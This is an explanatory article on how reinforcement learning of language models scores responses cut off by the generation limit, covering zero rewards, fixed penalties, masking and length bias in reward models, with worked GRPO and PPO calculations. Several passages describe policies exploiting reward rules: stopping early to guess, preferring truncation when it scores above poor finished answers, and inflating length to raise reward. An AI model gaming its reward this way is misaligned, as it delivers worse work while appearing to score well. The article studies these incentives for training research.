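# Maximum response length and the treatment of truncated responses in reinforcement learning of language models

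## What happens when a response hits the generation limit

Reinforcement learning is one of the last stages in building a language model. The model writes responses to many prompts, a scoring procedure gives each response a number (the reward), and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers first relied on this method to fit chatbots to people's preferences, calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many groups have used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

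Whoever runs the training sets a maximum response length, called the generation limit or cap. Some responses reach the limit before they are finished, and whoever runs the training must decide how to score these. The optimiser uses the score to update the model, so this decision affects how long the model's later responses are and how often they reach a correct answer.

### How a response ends

A language model produces text in tokens, chunks of a few characters each. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Reinforcement learning researchers call a rule for choosing the next step a "policy", and here the policy is the language model being trained.

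One token in the vocabulary stands for no text at all. It is the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, and the response is over when the software draws it. If that draw never comes, the software stops at the limit. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, used the standard arrangement when they tested seven small reasoning models on programming tasks: each model wrote until it produced the EOS token or had used up 32k tokens. A truncated response is one that the limit stopped. The truncation ratio is the share of sampled responses that end this way. (Some papers call it the clip ratio, which has nothing to do with the "clipping" in the PPO algorithm described below.)

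A response can lack an answer without having reached the generation limit. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies how fine-tuning can damage reasoning models. It reports that 78.9% of one fine-tuned model's responses to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, broke off inside their reasoning, yet none had reached the limit. The model had produced the EOS token too early, so a higher limit would not have helped.

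The prompt usually doesn't mention the limit, so at token 8,000 the model computes the same probabilities whether the limit is 8,192 or 32,768. Only the rewards carry information about the limit, which is why the choice of reward for truncated responses matters so much.

### Why there is a limit

Part of the reason is memory. While writing, the model stores intermediate results for every token so far (the KV cache) to avoid recomputing them. Qin, He and colleagues (2025) report that in *Seer*, a system from Moonshot AI, the cache for a single long response can grow from a few hundred megabytes to tens of gigabytes. When memory runs out, the system has to discard some responses' caches and rebuild them later.

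Long responses slow training mainly by making the rest of the batch wait. Synchronous training does not update the weights until every response in the batch is complete, and response lengths vary widely. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that in a batch of 512, 80% of the responses end within 3,000 tokens, while about 5% can run up to the limit. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a long response takes many sequential steps. *DORA* (2026), a training system, notes that extra hardware cannot remove the delay caused by the longest responses.

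Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, measured how stragglers slow generation when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model writes 128 responses at a time to mathematics problems. Exactly one response was still running for 46% to 82% of the generation time, depending on the maximum length. With a maximum of 16K tokens, the average throughput of each graphics processor (GPU) fell from 13.71 teraflops while the batch was full to 0.11 near the end. Generation took up 64% to 82% of each training iteration, and its share grew with the maximum length. The amount of wasted GPU time depends on the workload, and *TIDE* (2026) reports that idling wastes up to 30% of GPU-hours.

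*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) collected 15,000 responses from each of three models under a cap of 65,536 tokens, to measure accuracy rather than for training. For one model, the last 11 requests took 53.9% of the running time.

A generation limit caps how much a single response can delay training. But it also cuts off long responses, which *DORA* describes as carrying rich learning signals that are essential to training. A limit that suits training may not suit testing, so papers often also report an evaluation limit, which is the token limit used when testing the finished model.

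### From reward to update

Rewards come mainly from reward models and verifiers. A reward model is a second neural network that returns a number for a finished response, and it is trained on human or AI judgements about which of two responses is better. A verifier is a program that checks whether the final answer is right, by comparing it with a known solution or by running the code. Verifiers usually give 1 for a right answer and 0 or −1 for a wrong one, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1.

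To turn rewards into an update, trainers use a policy gradient. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy produces response y, r(y) for its reward, and J for the expected reward. Then

∇J = average over sampled responses of r(y) · ∇ log π(y).

The symbol ∇ log π(y) stands for the direction of change in the weights that most quickly makes response y more likely. Each response contributes a change in its own direction, weighted by its reward.

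This estimate is noisy, and trainers steady it by subtracting a baseline, a guess at the reward that the prompt would earn on average. The difference is the advantage. A response with a positive advantage becomes more likely, one with a negative advantage less likely, and one with an advantage of zero exerts no pull of its own. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the algorithm of most early RLHF work, usually gets its baseline from a critic, a further network that predicts the expected reward, and it also limits the size of each update. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm behind R1, does without the critic. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

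Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Every token of response i gets the same advantage Aᵢ. If a response makes nine good steps and then hits the generation limit, the tokens in those steps still get the advantage computed for the whole response.

Truncated responses are the longest in the batch, so their effect on the loss also depends on how it weights responses of different lengths. The original GRPO averages over the tokens within each response and then over responses, so every response has equal weight. *DAPO* (2025), an influential open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, averages over all tokens at once, so a response's weight is proportional to its length. If five finished responses average 2,000 tokens and three others are truncated at 8,192, the three truncated responses contain 71% of the tokens.

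### Eight responses to one prompt

For example, a model might sample eight responses to a mathematics problem. Three finish with the right answer, two with a wrong answer, and the limit truncates the other three. The trainer gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else.

The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each of the other five gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. (The formula doesn't define which standard deviation to use. These figures use the population version; software that divides by G − 1 gets +1.21 and −0.72.) Giving all five a reward of −1 instead of 0 leaves the advantages unchanged, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel any uniform shift or stretch of the rewards.

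The three truncated responses therefore receive the same training signal as the two wrong ones. Whether that signal is appropriate depends on how the truncated responses would have continued past the limit.

### What the limit cuts off

With more tokens, a truncated response might have reached a right answer, reached a wrong one, or ended without an answer. It may also have been stuck repeating the same passage, in which case no higher limit would have let it finish.

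Some truncated responses needed only more room to finish. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens cut the share of truncated responses from 9.6% to 3.2%. Most of them could therefore finish, though this doesn't show that they finished well. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding performance, also reports accuracy. One model hit a cap of 128k tokens in 150 of 500 runs. With a cap of 250k, it did so in 124 of 500, and its accuracy rose from 66.8% to 70.0%, or 16 more correct runs. The two sets of runs were separate samples, so some of the gain may be luck.

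*Know When to Stop* (2026) reports that a small Nemotron model's responses to hard problems fell into two clusters by length. Those under 2,000 tokens were right 88% of the time, while those between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens were right 0.6% of the time. Length may not have caused the errors, since the hardest of these problems probably produced most of the long responses. Still, cutting this model off at 10,000 tokens would have lost almost no right answers.

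Repetition is the best-measured behavior of responses that hit the limit. Twist and colleagues defined a loop as a repeated stretch covering at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. They found one in 94% of the responses that used up all 32k tokens while still reasoning. Among responses that reasoned for more than 16k tokens but did reach an answer, 99% had no loop. However, they always chose the most probable token, which readily produces loops, whereas training samples tokens at random. Chen did sample at random, and 31 of 45,000 responses reached the 65,536-token cap. Of those 31, 25 still ended in exact repetition.

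*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) traces some loops to reasoning steps that are hard for a model to learn. The researchers stopped one small model's reasoning at a contradiction, then sampled 50 continuations from it and 50 from its stronger teacher at each of two randomness settings. The teacher was far more likely to take the step that led out of the contradiction.

The proportion of truncated responses that are repetition loops probably depends on the limit. At 65,536 tokens, truncation was very rare and mostly due to repetition. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, set a limit of 8K tokens for a model that tended to write long solutions, and about 40% of its responses were truncated at the start of training. Most of those were probably not loops. A tight limit should cut off more responses that were still making useful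 progress, but this is a guess, because the two studies also differ in models and problems.

A verifier cannot make any of these distinctions. When it finds no final answer, it marks the response as a failure. *PAEC* (2026) notes that even where the partial reasoning is potentially useful, the verifier has no reliable way to reward it. *DAPO* calls the result reward noise, because sound reasoning can be penalized for its length alone. In the earlier example of eight responses, one of the three truncated ones might have needed just a few hundred more tokens to reach the right answer. With those tokens, the group mean would have been 0.5, and that response's advantage would have been +1.00 instead of −0.77. The advantages of the other three right responses would have dropped from +1.29 to +1.00, since success would have been less unusual.

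Whether a truncated response would have been right is a matter of probability, because each token is drawn at random. A hundred continuations from the same cut would give some right answers and some wrong ones. Repetition is easier to recognise, and the model's internal attention patterns, which an ordinary reward does not use, contain signs of it. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted responses into direct answers, effective reflection, excessive reflection (reconsidering long after progress has stopped) and persistent looping. Its classifier used these attention patterns to recognise the four states with an average score of 89.8% (micro-F1, where 100% is perfect).

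### Finish more often, or answer better

He and colleagues worked out what a trainer optimises by scoring truncated responses 0. For one prompt, let p be the completion probability, the chance that the policy finishes a response within the limit. Let a be the accuracy among completed responses. Every response is either complete or truncated, so the expected reward is

J = p · (average reward if complete) + (1 − p) · (average reward if truncated).

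With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average for complete responses is just a. The average for truncated responses is 0, and the second term disappears:

J = p · a.

In the example, p is 5/8 and a is 3/5, so p · a is 0.375, the mean reward from before. Averaging p · a over all prompts gives the objective for the whole training run.

Truncated responses get zero because of the scoring rule, and a more lenient rule would give a different result. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) also separates truncated from completed responses, but at test time. Using rules for extracting partial answers, it recovered right answers from 31.8% of truncated responses on GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens, while 99.0% of completed responses were right. With a limit of 128 tokens, it recovered almost no right answers from truncated responses.

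Both p and a depend on the model's weights. By the product rule,

∇J = a · ∇p + p · ∇a.

The first term pushes the policy to finish more often, and the second pushes it to answer better when it does finish. The first push grows with a. On a prompt where the model never gets the right answer, a is 0 and finishing brings no reward. The push is greatest on prompts that the model answers well whenever it has enough tokens to finish.

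A single response's reward minus the mean is likewise the sum of a part for finishing and a part for answering. For a completed response, the finishing part is a · (1 − p) and the answering part is the reward minus a. For a truncated response, the finishing part is −a · p and the answering part is 0.

| Responses | Reward minus mean | Part for finishing | Part for answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 finished, right | +0.625 | +0.225 | +0.400 |
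| 2 finished, wrong | −0.375 | +0.225 | −0.600 |
| 3 truncated | −0.375 | −0.375 | 0 |

Dividing the first column of numbers by 0.484 recovers the advantages of +1.29 and −0.77. A wrong answer gets some credit for ending but loses more for being wrong. A truncated response has the same total loss, but all of it comes from not ending, and its contribution to the update contains no information about the quality of the mathematics.

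Raising one term can also lower the other. Suppose the policy learns to stop early and guess, so that it always finishes (p = 1) but only 40% of its answers are right. Its expected reward rises from 0.375 to 0.40, although accuracy among completed responses falls from 60% to 40%. The objective does not prevent this. A policy can also raise p without losing accuracy, by dropping loops and needless rechecking, and the formula does not determine which of the two will happen in a training run.

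A trainer who accepts some pressure toward shorter responses can score a truncated response as a failure, like any wrong answer. The trainer can instead give every truncated response the same fixed penalty, which may be lower than the reward for a poor but finished response. A soft length penalty begins below the limit and grows as the response approaches it, so the response loses reward before it is cut off. Masking leaves truncated responses out of the policy loss (*DAPO* calls this overlong filtering), but the trainer must then choose whether to count their rewards in the group's mean and standard deviation. A staged limit starts low and rises during training. The trainer can also avoid truncation by making the model answer from the reasoning it has so far, or by saving the unfinished response and resuming it in a later training step.

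## Fixed penalties for unfinished responses in preference-based RLHF

A verifier can mark an unfinished response wrong, but a reward model has no such default, because people's choices between finished texts don't determine how to score an incomplete one. Early RLHF developers instead gave unfinished responses a fixed penalty, a constant used in place of the reward model's score.

### A score that exists only at the end

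Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts, using open models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Their reward model computes a score at every token of a post and its summary, but its training adjusts only the score at the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. In one example, the scores stayed mostly between −7 and −4 until the last few tokens, and the score at the EOS token was 0.65. A summary cut off by the generation limit has no EOS token, so a trainer who uses the score at its last token instead gets a value that was never trained to reflect the summary's quality.

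Even a valid score has no natural zero. For a pair of responses, A and B, training usually fits

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A preference-based reward model uses only the difference between two responses' scores to predict which one people prefer, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. The developer therefore has to choose a zero point before a fixed penalty such as −1 has a definite meaning.

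### OpenAI's rules of 2019 and 2020

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. The policy always wrote 24 tokens. To make comparisons easier for human labelers, the researchers showed them only continuations with a period between tokens 16 and 24, and cut the text at that period. During reinforcement learning, a continuation without such a period got a fixed reward of −1. For summaries of up to 75 tokens, the rule required a newline between tokens 55 and 75.

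This rule tested for a punctuation mark or line break in a certain window, not for the EOS token, so a continuation whose only period came at token 10 failed. Ziegler and colleagues described the period as a crude stand-in for the end of a sentence. They also scaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs, which put −1 one standard deviation below the average. If the scores were normally distributed, about 16% of those outputs would have scored below −1.

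A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used larger models and defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens, so the limit was part of the goal and not only a way to save computing time. They shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. An episode ended when the policy produced the EOS token.

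It is less certain how OpenAI treated summaries without an EOS token in 2020. Huang and colleagues studied the released code and model, and found that the model's summaries always had fewer than 48 tokens and ended with the EOS token. They "suspect" that OpenAI replaced the score of any unfinished summary with −1, as in 2019. This is plausible, but the −1 is documented only for the 2019 punctuation rule.

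### The EOS trick

Huang and colleagues call their reconstruction the "EOS trick". The software samples 48 tokens for every summary, without stopping at an EOS token. (The reproduction samples 53, because its tokenizer divides text differently.) It then finds the first EOS token and overwrites everything after it with padding. The reward model scores what remains. If there is no EOS token, the software replaces the score with −1. This gives every response a defined reward, and training pushes the policy to end its responses within the limit.

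A trainer could also subtract a constant from the reward model's score instead of replacing it, but the result would still include that meaningless score. Huang and colleagues show a response in which an untuned base model repeats itself until the text breaks off. Their largest reward model scored it −6.7. Replacing the score with −1 would raise it, while subtracting 1 would lower it to −7.7.

The trick works only if the policy sometimes produces an EOS token. Developers often use the same token for padding, but Huang and colleagues advise against this. Software for supervised fine-tuning (the training on example texts that comes before reinforcement learning) ignores padding, so it would also ignore the EOS token, and the model wouldn't learn to end its summaries. When reinforcement learning began, nearly every response would be unfinished and receive −1, leaving the optimiser almost no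 differences to learn from.

### When not finishing pays

If finished responses to a prompt average a reward of m and unfinished ones get the constant c, the gradient from the previous section becomes

∇J = (m − c) · ∇p + p · ∇m,

where p is again the completion probability. The pressure to finish is now proportional to m − c instead of the accuracy. Unlike accuracy, m − c can be negative. Suppose finished responses to a hard prompt average −1.8 and the constant is −1. Then m − c is −0.8, and training makes the policy *less* likely to finish.

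A finished summary can score below the fixed −1 given to an unfinished one. Huang and colleagues print several summaries of the same post, with scores from their largest reward model. The summary from their smallest supervised model scored −3.4 and the human reference summary scored −1.7, so an unfinished summary would have scored higher than either. After PPO, the small model's summary scored 2.9, almost 4 points more than an unfinished one would have received.

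The KL penalty weakly counteracts this incentive. RLHF trainers usually deduct β · log(π/π₀) from the reward, where π and π₀ are the response's probabilities under the current and starting policies, to discourage large departures from the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy would end its summary with probability 0.9 at some point. A policy that always continues there incurs a penalty of β · ln 10, or 0.115 at the β of 0.05 that both Stiennon and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used. Continuing past three such points reduces the reward by about 0.35, less than the 0.8 the policy gains by not finishing.

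In practice, the constant of −1 seems to have been low enough, since Huang and colleagues report that their trained models always learned to end their summaries. This is probably because the summaries improved quickly on most prompts and the models' tendency to finish generalized to the rest.

### A larger constant and its cost

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter chat model with responses of up to 1,024 tokens and gave truncated responses a much larger penalty, with −10 as an example. Under the preference formula, a response that scores −1 loses to one that scores 0 about 73% of the time, while the odds against a response that scores −10 are about 22,000 to 1. Few finished responses would score that low, so truncation should hardly ever earn more than finishing. The penalty was not standard at the time, and in a comparison of five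 PPO implementations, Ivison and colleagues list only their own as using it.

A large fixed penalty can weaken the training signal from finished responses when the trainer normalises rewards across a batch, as GRPO does within a group. For example, a batch of 64 might contain 63 finished responses, whose rewards have mean 0 and variance 1, and one truncated response with a reward of −10. The batch mean is −10/64 = −0.16. The mean of the squared rewards is (63 + 100)/64 = 2.55, so the standard deviation is √(2.55 − 0.02) = 1.59. Normalisation divides by this standard deviation, so the difference in reward between any two finished responses shrinks to 1/1.59, or 63%, of what it would be without the truncated response.

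The next table gives the remaining share for other constants and other numbers of truncated responses.

| Constant | 1 of 64 truncated | 4 of 64 truncated | 8 of 64 truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| −3 | 94% | 83% | 73% |
| −10 | 63% | 38% | 29% |

A constant of −3 would still have given an unfinished response a higher reward than the summary that scored −3.4. The loss of signal is worst early in training, when many responses may be truncated, and it shrinks if the policy learns to finish.

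Ivison and colleagues did not normalise rewards. They did normalise the advantages, which PPO computes for each token, and a similar calculation applies. The difference between the final reward and the critic's prediction enters at the last token and spreads backwards, shrinking by a factor of 0.95 per token in their settings. A difference of −10 spreads in the same pattern as a difference of 1, so the standard deviation again grows by a factor of about 1.6. (This assumes that the critic makes only small errors earlier in the response. A critic that learns to expect truncation would also reduce the effect.)

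The penalty weakens as it spreads backward from the cut, with less than 5% remaining sixty tokens earlier. At first, it therefore falls mainly on the last few dozen tokens, not on whatever made the response long. It affects earlier tokens only as the critic learns which partial responses tend to exceed the length limit.

Ivison and colleagues found their training quite robust to reward models with different output ranges. The pilot experiments they list varied the KL coefficient, the batch size and the number of passes through the data, but not the penalty of −10, so this robustness is weak evidence that the penalty is a good value.

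The right penalty size also depends on the reward model. On validation summaries, Huang and colleagues' 2.8-billion-parameter reward model had a mean score of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.4, while their 6.9-billion-parameter model had a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 1.9. A fixed score of −1 is therefore 1.4 standard deviations below the first mean and 3.0 below the second. A trainer who copies a constant from another project without checking the reward model's scores may get a much milder or harsher penalty than intended.

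### Incomplete agent trajectories

A fixed penalty is easier to judge when the scores of finished responses have known bounds. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su et al., 2026) trained tool-using language models to avoid harmful actions while still completing legitimate tasks. A trajectory is everything the model does on one task, including its reasoning, tool calls and final reply. A rubric, which is a checklist written for each task, scores the trajectory on tool choice, the inputs to the tools, the final reply and helpfulness. In simple cases, the rubric score is 2s − 1, where s is the weighted share of criteria satisfied, so it runs from −1 to 1. A finished trajectory with no reasoning in its final response loses 0.6 from its score. A trajectory cut off by the token limit gets −0.5, because the rubric can't judge it reliably.

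The break-even point is s = 0.25, where 2s − 1 = −0.5. An agent that satisfies less than a quarter of the weighted criteria gets a higher reward by running out of tokens. If it leaves out its reasoning, it needs s above 0.55 to get a higher reward than an unfinished trajectory. The penalty also doesn't depend on what the agent did before the cutoff, so an agent that makes a harmful tool call and then runs over the limit gets the same −0.5 as one that did nothing wrong.

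GRPO can magnify a small reward difference in favor of not finishing. Loye and colleagues compared their method with a simpler reward based on a separate safety model. A finished trajectory gets 1 if the model judges it safe and −1 if unsafe, and an unfinished one again gets −0.5. They sampled eight trajectories per task. If seven finish and are unsafe while the eighth is truncated, the mean reward is −0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.165. The truncated trajectory then gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single right answer among seven wrong ones would get, and each of the others gets −0.38.

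With this simpler reward, one of the three trained models, GLM-4.7-Flash, degenerated into failures such as repetitive text or missing tool calls. The evidence doesn't establish that the −0.5 for unfinished trajectories was the cause. The same model also collapsed under a rule-based reward that gave unfinished trajectories 0, penalizing them no more than any other failure. The other two models didn't collapse with the simpler reward, and none of the three did with the full rubric reward, which uses the same −0.5. With the full reward, the average risk score of Qwen3-8B fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, but this result reflects the whole method and doesn't isolate the effect of the constant.

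### Reward models that favour length

The fixed penalty affects only responses that exceed the length limit, but many reward models make such responses more common by giving higher scores to longer text. Stiennon and colleagues noticed that their trained policies wrote summaries near the upper end of the allowed length. At 6.7 billion parameters, length differences explained about a third of the gap in human preference between the RLHF model and the supervised model.

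*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the correlation between response length and reward using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three sets of preference data: WebGPT (human judgements of answers to general questions), Stack (votes on technical answers) and RLCD (machine-made preferences between replies in conversations). Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The preference data favoured longer responses much less strongly, since always choosing the longer response would have matched the recorded preference 56% to 63% of the time.

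Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into groups of similar length and compared rewards within each group to see what PPO had improved. Only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, a simulated panel of judges preferred the resulting model to the starting one 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary PPO. The judges were language models that may favour long answers, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the reward analysis.

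When reward grows with length, training moves responses closer to the generation limit, and the constant reward given to truncated responses determines how close the average length should get. In the WebGPT run, the reward rose by 0.70 while the average length rose by 130 tokens, or roughly half a point per 100 tokens. The following estimates assume that this rate continues, that a response finishing just below the limit scores 2, and that lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens. Expected reward is then highest at the average length where the gain from one more token equals the added risk of truncation times the reward lost by it. With a constant of −1, this length is about 140 tokens below the limit, and 8% of responses are truncated. With −10, it is about 210 tokens below, and fewer than 2% are truncated. Under these assumptions, neither distance depends on the limit, so raising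 the limit by 1,000 tokens makes responses 1,000 tokens longer.

Singhal and colleagues' results suggest that without a fixed penalty for unfinished responses, a policy may not learn to stop before the cap. Their account of the training settings mentions no such penalty. On Stack, the average length after PPO was 257 tokens with a test cap of 256, so practically every response must have hit the cap. On WebGPT, they capped training responses at 156 tokens, but the trained policy averaged 230 tokens with a test cap of 256, so it had not learned to finish within the training cap. By contrast, the OpenAI model that Huang and colleagues examined, probably trained with a penalty of −1, always finished within its limit. The models and tasks differ too much for this to count as a controlled comparison.

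### Attempts to hold length down

Singhal and colleagues tried four changes to PPO. They tripled the KL coefficient, from 0.04 to 0.12. They rescaled the reward using running averages of its mean and standard deviation. They added a length term that lowers the reward steadily as a response grows. Finally, they replaced each output above a length threshold with another drawn at random from the batch. The table gives average lengths in tokens, with the share of simulated comparisons won against ordinary PPO in brackets. "Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training.

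| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Ordinary PPO | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Rescaled reward | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Length term | failed | failed | 72 (44%) |
| Omitting long outputs | 127 (48%) | failed | failed |

Omission, an early relative of masking, doesn't reinforce outputs above a length threshold. Singhal and colleagues set the threshold 24 tokens above the starting model's typical length, or about 124 tokens on WebGPT, 224 on Stack and 74 on RLCD. On WebGPT, omission removed most of the growth in length, and its win rate of 48% was not significantly different from ordinary PPO's. The policy kept a little under half of the reward gain. Its outputs still averaged 127 tokens, slightly above the threshold, which is possible because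 omission doesn't penalise long outputs.

The failures on Stack and RLCD fit Singhal and colleagues' view that PPO gained much of its reward by making responses longer. When they prevented this, the reward stopped rising. However, the threshold was so close to the starting average that it must also have removed many ordinary outputs, and losing those may itself have made learning harder. They also tried a fixed deduction for responses past a length threshold, the closest of their variants to the EOS trick, and saw similar failures. Stricter constraints generally made training less likely to succeed. A penalty just above the average length affects many more responses at the start of training than a penalty at a distant cap.

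Changing the reward model worked better in one case. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that the preferred response was longer about as often as it was shorter, which reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO with the new reward model shortened responses from 203 tokens to 148, and its policy won 57% of comparisons against ordinary PPO. On RLCD the same balancing left a correlation of 0.62, and on WebGPT it reduced the reward model's accuracy to 53%, near chance. A reward model for harmlessness, trained on different data, showed a correlation of about −0.3, and PPO with it did not lengthen responses. How strongly training drives responses toward the length limit therefore depends on what the reward model has learned to score highly, which a penalty at the limit does not change.

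## Scoring truncated answers as failures in reasoning training

When a verifier marks truncated responses wrong, researchers do not have to choose a fixed reward for them. The reward then depends on length even without an explicit length rule, and it can shorten responses about as much as some rewards designed to do so.

### A length penalty that nobody wrote

Written out in full, the default reward is

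r = 1 if the answer is right and the response has at most L tokens; otherwise r = 0,

where L is the generation limit. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, give the same formula as the simplest way to penalise length. *SLAT* (2026) uses practically the same rule, with L set to 1,024, as a baseline for its own length penalty. A trainer who only wants to save memory and a trainer who wants shorter answers are therefore optimising the same function.

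Truncation lowers the reward only for responses that would have been correct, since a wrong answer receives 0 whether or not it finishes. A correct response's reward drops from 1 to 0 if it runs even one token over the limit, but lengths vary between samples, so the expected reward changes smoothly with the average length. Suppose that 80% of a model's answers to a prompt would be correct at any length, that lengths follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens, and that the limit is 8,192. Shortening the average response from 7,000 tokens to 6,000 raises the expected reward from 0.58 to 0.69, while shortening it from 4,000 to 3,000 adds only 0.01 because nearly every response already fits.

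Many methods for shortening reasoning add a length term to the reward and also train under a much lower length limit than the model's earlier training. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the limit alone. The study started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small mathematics model previously trained with a final limit of 24K, and ran plain GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and a 4K limit. Average length on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 5,118 to 3,775 tokens, while accuracy rose from 52.4% to 53.6%. LAPO, a method that does target length, reached 4,127 tokens and 53.3% under the same limit. L1-Max, which trains a model to stay within a stated maximum, shortened responses much further, to 1,828 tokens, but its accuracy was 48.0%.

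Responses also became shorter on subjects outside the training data. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they shrank from 4,860 tokens to 1,515, and accuracy fell from 35.7% to 32.5%.

These scores come from the checkpoint with the best balance of accuracy and length on a validation set. As training continued, responses kept getting shorter, but accuracy fluctuated and gradually declined. Wang and colleagues suspect that accuracy declined because sound but unfinished reasoning was scored as zero. To see how often this happened, they took responses of up to 8K tokens from the starting model and cut them at 4K. About 29% of the correct responses then failed the verifier, and most of those had lost only the final answer or the closing steps.

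Their remedy sets the advantage to zero for some steps. In a failed response, it stops penalizing the 30% of steps to which the model gave the highest probability, and in a correct response, it stops reinforcing the 30% with the lowest. Accuracy rose to 54.5% with 3,407 tokens. The gain is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the remedy also changes how correct responses are treated.

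### Skywork-OR1's first stage

The 8K run by He and colleagues was the first stage of training Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, and they scored truncated responses as failures. The limit truncated about 40% of responses at first. The average reward rose from the start, but during the first 100 steps it rose mainly because more responses finished (p in the earlier formula J = p · a). Accuracy among finished responses (a) fell sharply during those steps and began to recover slightly only afterward.

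The fall in *a* doesn't necessarily mean that the model's reasoning got worse. Suppose that 60 of 100 responses finish at first and 42 of those are right, which is 70%. Later in training, 20 more responses finish, all on harder problems, and 8 of them are right. Now 50 of 80 finished responses are right, or 62.5%, although no answer has become worse and the average reward has risen from 0.42 to 0.50. The training curves are batch averages, so the fall could come from this change in the mix of problems or from a real loss of quality.

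A test with a much higher limit gives better evidence. He and colleagues evaluated the model at 32K tokens on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for strong high-school students. After the 8K stage, its accuracy was about the same as the starting model's, and its average response had shrunk from roughly 12,500 tokens to 5,400. So whatever the model lost in the first 100 steps did not leave it less accurate on this test. When later stages raised the limit, both length and accuracy increased. He and colleagues also tried masking truncated responses and decided to keep scoring them as failures.

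### DLER and the choice of optimiser

Other researchers have deliberately lowered the limit. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discarded everything past the limit and reduced the limit over several rounds of training. Such methods often reduced accuracy, and researchers responded with more elaborate length penalties. In *DLER*, a project led by NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the penalty did not cause this loss and that plain truncation works well once the optimiser can handle it.

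They trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter R1 distillations on about 40,000 competition problems, with a limit of 4,000 tokens per response, 16 responses per prompt and 512 prompts per batch. Before training, they measured the variance of the 7B model's advantages for each prompt at four length limits and averaged the results.

| Generation limit (tokens) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
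| Average advantage variance | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Liu and colleagues interpret the higher variance at tight limits as noise that biases GRPO's advantages, but it could instead mean that tight limits gave more prompts a usable signal. A reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25 (0.27 if the software divides by G − 1), so 0.40 can't be the variance of the raw rewards, and the paper doesn't explain the scale. If 0.40 is the variance of GRPO's normalised advantages, it means that 40% of prompts had mixed results, because a prompt with both successes and failures has a variance of 1 and a prompt with 16 identical rewards has a variance of 0. Their proof of bias doesn't settle which interpretation is right, because it assumes normally distributed rewards and counts any difference from the unnormalised advantage as bias, although normalisation is supposed to change the scale.

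Their remedy for this problem has clearer support. They still subtract the group's mean reward, but they divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. This reduces the influence of isolated successes, which under a tight limit are often just unusually short responses to problems the model normally solves at greater length. If one of 16 responses to a prompt succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1.00 for a success in an evenly split group. With a shared divisor, the ratio between the two drops from 3.9 to 1.9. On AIME 2024, accuracy kept falling under GRPO, but with batch-wise division it began to recover after about 100 steps and was about 3 points higher than GRPO's at a similar length.

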